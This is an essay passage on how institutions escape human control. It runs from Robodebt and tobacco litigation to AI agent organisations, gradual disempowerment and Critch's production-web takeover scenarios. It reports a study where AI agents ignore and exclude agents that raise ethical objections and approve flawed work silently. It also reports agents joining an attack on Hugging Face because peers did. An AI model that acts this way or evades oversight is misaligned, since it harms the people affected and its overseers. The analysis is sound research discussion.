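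Two cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. But it had also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who agreed with the critics. The government conceded the second case, and in November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged figures alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The government had promised that the budget package that included Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the scheme's net cost at about $565 million.

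### How much of it was the software?

A clerk could have done the averaging by hand. Officers had sometimes used averages before 2015, and the recipient had often agreed that they matched what he had earned. The department had also used computers to compare the same records for years without a scandal. The change in 2015 was that officials and ministers decided to treat a mismatch as a debt.

The scheme also did harm when people ran it. In 2015 the department tried a manual version, in which staff raised debts from unconfirmed tax figures if the person did not reply. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers, and the averaging continued. The scheme did not improve when people did more of the work, which suggests that software was not the main cause of the harm.

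But the government could not have carried out the plan, or expected to profit from it, without software. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 cases. Once the online system was running, the department sent as many notices in a week as it had reviewed files in a year. The Australian Academy of the Humanities says that staff following the same procedure could have made the same miscalculations, but more slowly, and that they might have been easier to argue with.

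Under the old procedure, an officer would have phoned the employer of the woman in the example and learned when her job ended. The new procedure left out that call. UNSW Allens Hub (2023) told the Commission that recipients had no effective access to a human arbiter because no appeals process worked in practice. In this respect Robodebt was an accountability sink, with a website in the role of the employee at the airline gate.

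Ministers kept control of the scheme and could have ended it at any time, but recipients and, less obviously, Parliament lost control. To make averaging lawful, the government would have needed a bill changing the terms of benefits years after people had received and spent them. The Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. The software put the change into effect without a vote. This goes well beyond what Bovens and Zouridis described, because the designers in their account were filling gaps in the law, whereas the department's system contradicted it.

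Incompetence and dishonesty probably both played a part in the scheme. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* quotes the judge who approved a settlement for the recipients, and who thought one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The Commission, which later took evidence from 115 witnesses, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Haste explains why the department launched a website that sometimes deleted people's earnings, but not why the legal problem disappeared from the cabinet papers within weeks.

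In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer says the Commission's message was that there should have been "a human in the loop". A Dutch scandal of the same period suggests that human review doesn't protect people if the officials' superiors and the courts tell them that harsh results are correct. The Dutch tax authority, which also paid parents an allowance for childcare, wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. A computer model scored applications for risk, and for some years it counted whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the selected files themselves. But the authority interpreted the law as requiring families to repay a whole year's allowance if they could not account for a small part of the costs, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

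The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a clear route to a review of any automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit such systems. According to UTS (2023), the government accepted the proposals for a legal framework and an auditor. Even so, Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* reports that another Australian system automatically cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024, although a new law was supposed to ensure that someone considered their circumstances first.

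Code does make some mistakes easier to repair. The department had applied the same wrong method to everyone, so once it admitted the mistake, it could work out whom to repay. The Dutch grants office could hardly have identified every girl whose official had assumed she could sew.

### Agents in place of staff

Robodebt ran on fixed rules. The Commission, as reported in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, describes a system that could take only a set of defined actions, whatever data it received. A language model could read a letter from someone who had worked for only half the year and identify why averaging their income over the whole year would be misleading, so an office using such models could bring judgement back to individual cases. But good judgement by each member of an office doesn't guarantee a good result.

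*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by giving the same tasks to a single AI model and to an AI organisation, in which several copies of the model had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards one goal. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly studied its Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published set of principles, so one might expect several copies to catch one another's lapses.

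Ten of the 12 tasks were for a business consultancy. The researchers based them on cases in which American federal agencies had punished companies. In one, a regional bank asks how to gain customers and raise its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly done this by discriminating against some borrowers, and it paid $335 million to settle the case. In the AI consultancy, managers, specialists and "interns" sent one another emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to imagine their discussion before writing its own proposal.

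The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and programmers approved each other's code. The first was to choose 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection where false stories tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

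Each result received a business score and what the researchers call an ethics score. For the consultancy, a language model graded the proposal's business value and, for ethics, how well it kept to Claude's principles. For the software, the researchers could measure the results directly. A news program scored well on business if its articles got many views and badly on ethics if many of them were false. They judged a sepsis program on its costs and on how many cases it missed.

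With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than a single agent, on average. In the consultancy, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because it refused the job more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about selling painkillers, for example, the single agent's proposals averaged 5.16 and the organisation's 3.42.

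A language model grader might simply give cautious wording higher scores, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave the single agent 0.72 for ethics and the organisations 0.38. The automatic grader had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was still there in the human ratings but somewhat smaller. The human raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics.

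The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so a team that is better at business will tend to score worse on ethics. The experiment therefore can't show that AI organisations behave worse at ordinary work, where the two seldom conflict. But a client would want to know how such a consultancy handles these conflicts before hiring it, because they are the cases that end in court.

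### How the objections got lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. One cause was the division of labour. A manager split the task into parts, and any limit it left out of the instructions for a part tended to be lost. An agent asked to project the revenue from a loan scheme, for example, has no reason to check who will be refused a loan. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, mostly did not. The single agent worked on the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

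The programs for choosing news show the same thing. The single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 attempts, while the software team relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

The other cause was that objections had no effect. In the consultancy, agents that were busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, and then left the objectors out of later emails. When some agents refused to take part, the others carried on without them, so the director that wrote the proposal heard mainly from agents that were willing. In the software team, one agent proposed a strategy that recommended as much false news as possible. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced program, but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference.

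People behave like this too. Wells Fargo's lawyers handled each complaint about sales separately, and Australian officials left a legal warning out of the next version of a document. Unlike Merton's officials, the agents had no pensions or promotions at stake, so dividing up the work may be enough to produce this behaviour. But the models were trained on a great deal of writing about human offices, so they may have been imitating some of it.

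Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and the gap did not depend much on the structure. Adding simple reviews did not close it either. This should discourage anyone who hopes to make an AI organisation safe by appointing an AI reviewer, though the researchers left stronger measures, such as monitoring agents or limits that bind the whole organisation, to later research.

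### How far the result reaches

The gap was much smaller with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in two of the three settings. The figures below are differences between the single agent and the organisation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Single agent's ethics lead, Opus 4.1 | Single agent's ethics lead, Opus 4.5 | Organisation's business lead, Opus 4.1 | Organisation's business lead, Opus 4.5 |
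|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| News articles | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |

In the consultancy and the sepsis task, the organisation's business advantage and ethical disadvantage both nearly vanished. Much of its earlier success may therefore have come from doing things the single agent would not do, rather than from better teamwork. In the news task, both arrangements improved by 0.213, so the gap between them did not change. Even there, a team of agents running the newer model scored 0.071 higher on ethics than a single agent running the older one.

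OpenAI's models showed no general gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1 scored about as badly alone as in an organisation. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its organisations were less effective than a single agent. The researchers also graded these models against OpenAI's published principles and found differences in only some of the tasks.

Developers have since released newer models, and the change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. If researchers outside the companies that make the models repeated the study with current ones, their results would be the best guide to whether the problem is fading. It would also help to include tasks in which ethics and profit don't conflict.

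In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the experiment to support the broader claim that a group of aligned AI systems need not be aligned, and that even an aligned group may do harm once it deals with people and institutions. The experiment supports the first part only as a warning that a developer who has tested one agent can't assume a team of them will behave as well. With Opus 4.5, most of the good behaviour did carry over from the agent to the team.

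Agents can also form a group that nobody designed. METR found that OpenAI's agents did this in the attack on Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue". This agent dropped its own objection, whereas in Shen and colleagues' consultancy the other agents shut out the one that objected.

Investigators can record what AI agents write to one another. Shen and colleagues could read every message, whereas Holmes needed ten months and more than 958,000 documents to find out who had known what about Robodebt. But somebody with authority still has to look at the record and act on it. Robodebt continued even though the Department of Social Services had the 2014 legal advice in its files the whole time.

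## Could a whole society's institutions drift away from human interests?

Robodebt ended because people outside the department could still put pressure on it. Journalists reported the false debts, recipients went to court, and ministers faced elections. This pressure works because governments depend on the public for votes, taxes and staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people, and that AI could end that need. Human influence over society would then shrink gradually as AI replaced human work and judgement, even if no AI system seized power.

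### Two kinds of control

A bus driver controls institutions explicitly when she votes against the mayor or boycotts a bakery that mistreats its staff. Usually she does neither, but institutions take account of her anyway. The bus company pays her because it can't run buses without drivers. The bakery makes bread she likes because she has wages to spend, and the council repairs her road partly because it depends on taxes from people like her. Kulveit and colleagues call this control implicit, and they think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

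Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
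5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys influence over the law.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could lose the power to influence what happens, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim needs qualifying, because being needed has often protected people's lives better than their freedom. Weber pointed out that slaves did not rule the societies that needed them. Kulveit and colleagues give public education as an example of a benefit states provided because they needed capable workers and willing soldiers. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose research they cite, found that rulers often expanded primary schooling after a civil war to teach obedience. An institution that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and useful, but they get a say in how it runs mainly when they can withhold what it needs.

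### An economy with fewer workers

Consumer spending amounts to about 70 per cent of American GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments for labour amount to about 60 per cent, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The two are connected because most people spend what they earn at work. If software replaces a bus driver, her wages go to whoever owns the software, and she has less to spend at the bakery.

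Labour's share has been less stable than that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses outside farming fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2016, before language models could do office work. Yet consumer spending rose slightly as a share of GDP over the same years. People also live on pensions, benefits, investments and credit, so a modest fall in labour's share need not reduce their weight as consumers. Nobody knows whether this would hold if labour's share fell close to zero.

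Firms would have reasons to replace people with AI besides the fear of losing business to rivals that did. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing. Employing a person brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. People may also speed up the change by preparing for it. Students who expect AI to take over translation will study something else, and ten years later a company that would rather hire a human translator will have fewer to choose from.

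Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or a basic income, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

One proposal for avoiding absolute disempowerment is for people to own the AI businesses, through shares or pension funds, or for governments to tax them and distribute the money. Kulveit replied in an online discussion that both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would rely more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. In his essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), he compares such answers to a shell game, because people who study the economy expect the state to fix the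 problem, while people who study the state expect culture or the economy to fix it. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the economy, the state and culture would all be becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

One reader of Kulveit's essay asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Retired people are a good counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, since governments pay for their care long after they stop working. Another reader answered that workers care about relatives who cannot work. Retired people also vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. The existing arrangement therefore shows that people without jobs can live well among people who have them, but not that they would live well in a society where hardly anyone works.

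### States that can live without taxpayers

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, to serve in the police and the army, and to apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all three needs. For taxes, they point to rentier states, which get their revenue from a resource such as oil. A ruler who doesn't need to tax people has less reason to bargain with them, and can use that money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

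Political scientists have tested this theory for decades. In a 2001 article, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even when he allowed for differences in wealth and looked beyond the Middle East. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending were part of the reason, and some that governments used oil money to fund repression.

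Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that the differences found in such comparisons may predate oil production rather than result from it. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were monarchies before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using records from as far back as 1800, to see whether the countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. In general they did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

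Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long period as a whole hid a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and from that point oil did make a move to democracy less likely. The same year, David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark found in a study of 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 that autocracies became less likely to turn democratic as they came to depend more on resource income, but that resource income had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, fits this pattern. It has remained a democracy and still taxes its citizens heavily.

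If the later studies are right, outside income helps unaccountable rulers stay that way but does not usually free elected governments from their voters. This is a narrower danger than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. A democracy that grew rich on AI would also start out more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

However, oil revenue only frees a government from needing taxpayers. The Shah of Iran's government relied largely on oil revenue, but it still needed workers to pump the oil. In the autumn of 1978 the oil workers went on strike, by the end of December exports had stopped, and in January the Shah left the country. Rulers have also needed the consent of their security forces. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers waiting in the city did not fire. A government with automated oil fields and automated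 police would not face either risk. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let such a government stop protests before they began. We can therefore learn little from oil states about a state that no longer needs workers or soldiers.

### A web of automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had earlier reached a similar conclusion by considering companies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. A friend who gets distracted catches up with the others, and the group still gets there even though different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

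Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, said "agent-agnostic" means that roles explain the outcome better than particular agents do. To understand such a failure in a market, he would ask whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators before asking what any one firm did.

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because they make deals faster than anyone else. Together they come to cover mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing, so they can keep going without outside suppliers. Critch calls this group a "production web".

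People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and competition law is little help because it mainly addresses harm to consumers, who are paying less than ever. By the time people realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, until people can no longer live.

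In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the first version the companies stopped using banks, but in a third the banks automate to keep up with them. All three versions end the same way because competition pushes each towards faster production. Critch infers that fixing one AI system or closing one company would not be enough without also reducing the competitive pressure. The three stories make the idea clear, but they aren't evidence that the ending is likely, since Critch chose it.

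### If every AI system is loyal

Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, replied that the story could happen only if the AI systems in it were failing the people they worked for. He argued that shareholders want breathable air as well as profits, so a loyal AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If machines can secure electricity for their factories, machines loyal to people could work just as hard to secure drinking water. He therefore thought the danger came from ordinary misalignment and the best remedy was to make each AI system do what its own user wants.

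Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of a fairly loyal system. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what they want. But the meetings slow the company down and rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without meetings. The chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would resume meetings, but they never reach an agreement. Critch concluded that researchers could do more good by working on how companies and countries bargain than by making individual systems more loyal.

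To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners satisfied while it drifts away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "misalignment" means. The rest is about how much people would have to give up to keep control, which Christiano thought would be very little.

Christiano illustrated this with saving. Suppose everyone reinvests 99 per cent of their income except one woman, who spends 5 per cent on living well and reinvests 95. If they all earn the same return, her wealth grows at 95/99 of the others' rate. By the time theirs has multiplied by 10,000, hers has multiplied by about 6,900 (10,000 to the power of 95/99). Her share of total wealth has fallen by about 31 per cent, though Christiano's rough figure was a half. A few such losses over an enormous period of growth would still leave people able to compete.

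The result depends a lot on how much she reinvests. At 25 per cent, which Christiano gave as the world's present saving rate, her wealth would grow only about tenfold and her share would fall to a thousandth of what it was. She would be richer but have almost no weight in the economy, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. She could afford to save more as she grew richer, so she might avoid this, but only if she kept her property and earned as much on it as the machines did.

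Critch worried more about speed and imitation than about saving. Even people with other aims might find that the easiest way to gain influence is to invest in the most ruthlessly productive companies or copy them, which would strengthen the companies they should fear.

Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that a few governments hold most of the world's power and have invaded countries over much less than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell each leader that unrestrained competition was going to kill everyone, including the leader. The great powers have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons for a similar reason. Someone objected that leaders might trust a system's military advice because it was good at other things. Two such systems could each threaten automatic retaliation, then start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman thought that systems capable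 enough to be given such powers should also be able to predict this outcome.

Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that people would die out this century because two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which he gave a 50 per cent chance that, once AI can match people generally, people would gradually cede control and then die out. These are personal judgements, and the change from one to the other shows how little evidence there is to base them on.

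Christiano's objection also applies to gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But he thinks the scenario is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people take power from the rest. He asks why a government's leaders would not notice if its AI systems began to bypass them to serve the state, and then change the systems' goals.

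Kulveit answered that institutions will align their AI systems with the institution's interests, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. For example, Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a real say over the customs their officials collected and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no such power. If a state's AI systems obeyed a president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both its citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

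A reader objected that kings did not lose power gradually. The English executed Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover. But monarchs lost much of their remaining power without open conflict. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse a bill passed by Parliament, in 1708. No monarch has used that power since, although no law has abolished it. The history therefore supports both views, because open conflict came first and a slow decline followed.

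Honest advisers would make a great difference to the outcome, because the disaster in Critch's story would no longer come as a surprise. But rival companies would still have to agree on how to avoid it. Like the Staffordshire potters, a board warned of disaster by its AI system would need one or more governments able and willing to bind its rivals too.

### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios describe people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the trend, such as an industry that grows rich, buys influence and grows richer. Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that opposes the trend, in which people see what is happening, organise and change it. He regards this omission as a form of technological determinism.

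His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. As AI spreads, he expects people who depend on it for their living to defend it and people who lose by it to organise against it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union might soften the effects with worker protection and social security, while the Chinese Communist Party could order deployment to slow.

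The conflict might even come before the technology. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause because they expect AI to transform human life. Although a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a prediction that AI will take over could prevent a takeover by provoking opposition.

Jedlička is right that the scenario underrates conflict, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and argue that AI policing could make both ineffective. They also answer his point about countries by arguing that if some give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in control, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least control. How serious this is depends on how large those benefits turn out to be.

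His historical cases also show what makes resistance work. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters lost too, but Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck reported in 2015 that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the following year, partly because its members feared worse unrest. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike, because the studios could not yet make their programmes without writers.

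Strikes and riots are thus among the ways people make implicit control explicit. They work because employers need the strikers and rulers fear crowds, and AI might remove both that need and that fear. Opposition is likely to achieve much more while workers can still strike than after they have lost their jobs. Jedlička accepts that society might drift for a long time before unrest, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

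### How far delegation has gone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The figures available in late 2026 were much narrower. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude was leading a quarter of the company's research and development. That is a large share of skilled work, but an AI developer is the kind of company most likely to delegate to AI, and people at Anthropic still had overall charge.

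Governments had delegated some decisions to computers long before. Dutch citizens kept their say over taxes when computers took over most tax returns, because they still elected the legislators who set the rates. But a strike by tax officials would presumably have stopped fewer returns than when clerks read every one.

That also suggests measuring how long an office would keep running if its staff walked out, which is close to Winner's idea of disconnecting a machine to see who depends on it. If the time grew from days to months, the staff would have lost much of their power to object, even if none had yet lost a job.

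## How well have people controlled institutions, and what carries over to AI?

If staff can no longer stop an institution by walking out, people need other ways to control it. The most drastic is to close it down. Weber thought a fully developed bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy, and later writers on American government often assumed that public agencies are never closed. Two researchers who counted closures reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they counted different agencies.

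### How often agencies and companies end

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that of 175 organisations that existed inside American government departments in 1923, only 27, about 15 per cent, had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

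Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so his count would miss an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also left out independent commissions, which may be easier to close than parts of a cabinet department.

Lewis included the short-lived agencies but none founded before 1946, so his sample leaves out the old agencies that had already shown they could last. His figures are a better guide to whether a new agency will survive, while Kaufman's are better for an established one.

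The count also depends on what it means for an agency to end. Lewis treats an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions have all changed, even if many of its staff carry on elsewhere. In 1995 a Republican Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its work. The same Congress ended the National Biological Service, but most of its people and tasks went to the Geological Survey. Some researchers count smaller changes as endings. *Organizational Demography* gives the example of the Dutch air traffic service, which got a new name in 1998 but continued as an organisation. Of these endings, only that of the Bureau of Mines would be much use to someone who wants an agency's activity to stop.

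Politics explains many of the closures. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of closure in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when a different party held the presidency than when the agency began. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at the start and the other now controlled both. Agencies that Congress created were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order.

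Elected politicians can therefore abolish agencies, but they don't always choose the ones that are failing. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and offended Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. A power to close agencies can make their staff afraid to report bad news.

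Closing an agency also takes knowledge and money. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency ages. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs. Because closure is expensive, their theory predicts that agencies are safest when the government's deficit is high, which is when politicians talk most about cutting waste.

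Companies disappear faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within a decade, and a company's industry and age made little difference. At that rate, about 31 of every 1,000 companies would remain after fifty years.

But only 4.5 per cent of the disappearances were bankruptcies and 3.5 per cent were liquidations, while 45.1 per cent were mergers or takeovers. When one brewery buys another, the acquired company disappears from the records, but its brewing may continue unchanged. A better test of control is whether people who tried to stop a harmful practice succeeded.

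### The cigarette companies

In December 1953, soon after researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other consideration and to pay for research. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that from at least 1953 until at least 2000 the companies falsely denied that smoking harmed health. She also found that they controlled the nicotine in cigarettes to keep people addicted, sold "light" brands as less harmful when they knew otherwise, and aimed their marketing at teenagers.

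The companies also suppressed what their own scientists learned. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would keep pressing a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it shut his laboratory. Because he had signed a secrecy agreement, he did not tell Congress what he had found until 1994, after the company released him.

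The companies resisted correction deliberately, to protect their sales. Their executives knew what was happening, so we don't need to suppose that the companies had minds of their own. But the policy survived several generations of executives, so replacing one of them would probably have achieved little.

Government action reduced smoking, but the tobacco companies continued their denials. Warning labels appeared in 1966, and cigarette advertising on television and radio ended in 1971. Smokers had been suing since 1954, but for four decades the companies paid no damages. They spent far more on lawyers than any smoker could afford, and they argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them.

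That changed in 1994, when journalists and a university professor received thousands of documents that a paralegal had secretly copied from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies. In the same year Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke, and it could afford a long case. Other states followed, and in November 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also had to close their joint research council and lobbying institute, stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, and open many of their files. They raised prices to cover the cost, and the higher prices discouraged smoking. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

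The federal government sued that year, and Kessler ruled seven years later. She thought the companies were likely to keep deceiving people unless a court stopped them, so she banned them from using words such as "light" and ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in November 2017, and signs went up in shops in 2023. Kessler could not make the companies hand over their past profits, because an appeals court had decided that the law allowed only measures to prevent future violations.

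The settlement with the states came nearly 45 years after the newspaper statement, and the first court-ordered correction nearly 64 years after it. In the 1990s smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so the delay led to a great many deaths. People did regain much of their control, though too late for millions. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022.

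### Tools that work on people

The settlement depended on a frightened industry and a few insiders who refused to keep quiet. Many of the usual tools for controlling organisations also rely on the fears and consciences of the people inside them, so these tools are the most likely to fail first when software does the work.

Incentive pay works because managers want money. In April 2017 the directors of Wells Fargo took back another $75 million in pay from two former executives, which should make their successors more careful. A language model has nothing to spend money on. The reward it receives in training serves to change the model and, unlike pay, gives it nothing that it could later lose.

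Personal liability works by making people fear punishment. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. A court can't imprison software, but it can punish the person who put the software to work. However, she may truthfully say that she had no idea what it would do, and the court may then hesitate to jail her.

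Whistleblowing is an important check on institutions, even though it is informal and relies on conscience. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and reported in 2010 that employees had brought 17 per cent of them to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. An office that replaced its staff with software would lose this source of information unless the developer had trained the software to report wrongdoing. Even then, someone would have to act on the reports, and in Shen and colleagues' consultancy the other agents ignored the ones that objected.

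Boards and auditors are less involved in the daily work, so they could still supervise an organisation run by software. Directors can do so only if they understand what the software is doing and have time to step in. Auditors gain the ability to test copies of the software. But both directors and auditors have interests of their own. For example, Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it.

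Only some of competition law's tools depend on fear. Leniency programmes let the first cartel member to confess escape punishment, so they work by making members afraid of one another. A break-up acts on a company's property, so it works even if nobody is afraid. In 1984 the American government split AT&T's local telephone business among seven new companies, and it could do the same to a company run entirely by software. The results may not last, though, since mergers had reunited four of the seven under the AT&T name by the end of 2006.

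An expiry date depends even less on the people inside. In Lewis's study, agencies that Congress or the president had set up as temporary were about 3.7 times as likely to close in a given year as otherwise similar ones. The date puts the burden on those who want the agency to continue. When the charter of the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, ran out in June 2015, its supporters needed five months to win a vote to revive it. An AI system's access to money or computers could likewise end on a fixed day unless a person renews it. But officials may renew access without checking the system, and the date does nothing if the system can renew its own access.

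Dissolution is the most powerful of these tools, and courts have good reason to use it rarely. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, after its staff had shredded Enron documents. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Switching off an AI system need not be so final, because its developer can keep a copy and restart it if the decision proves wrong. But a shutdown fails if another copy is running where nobody can find it.

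### Filling the gaps in a contract

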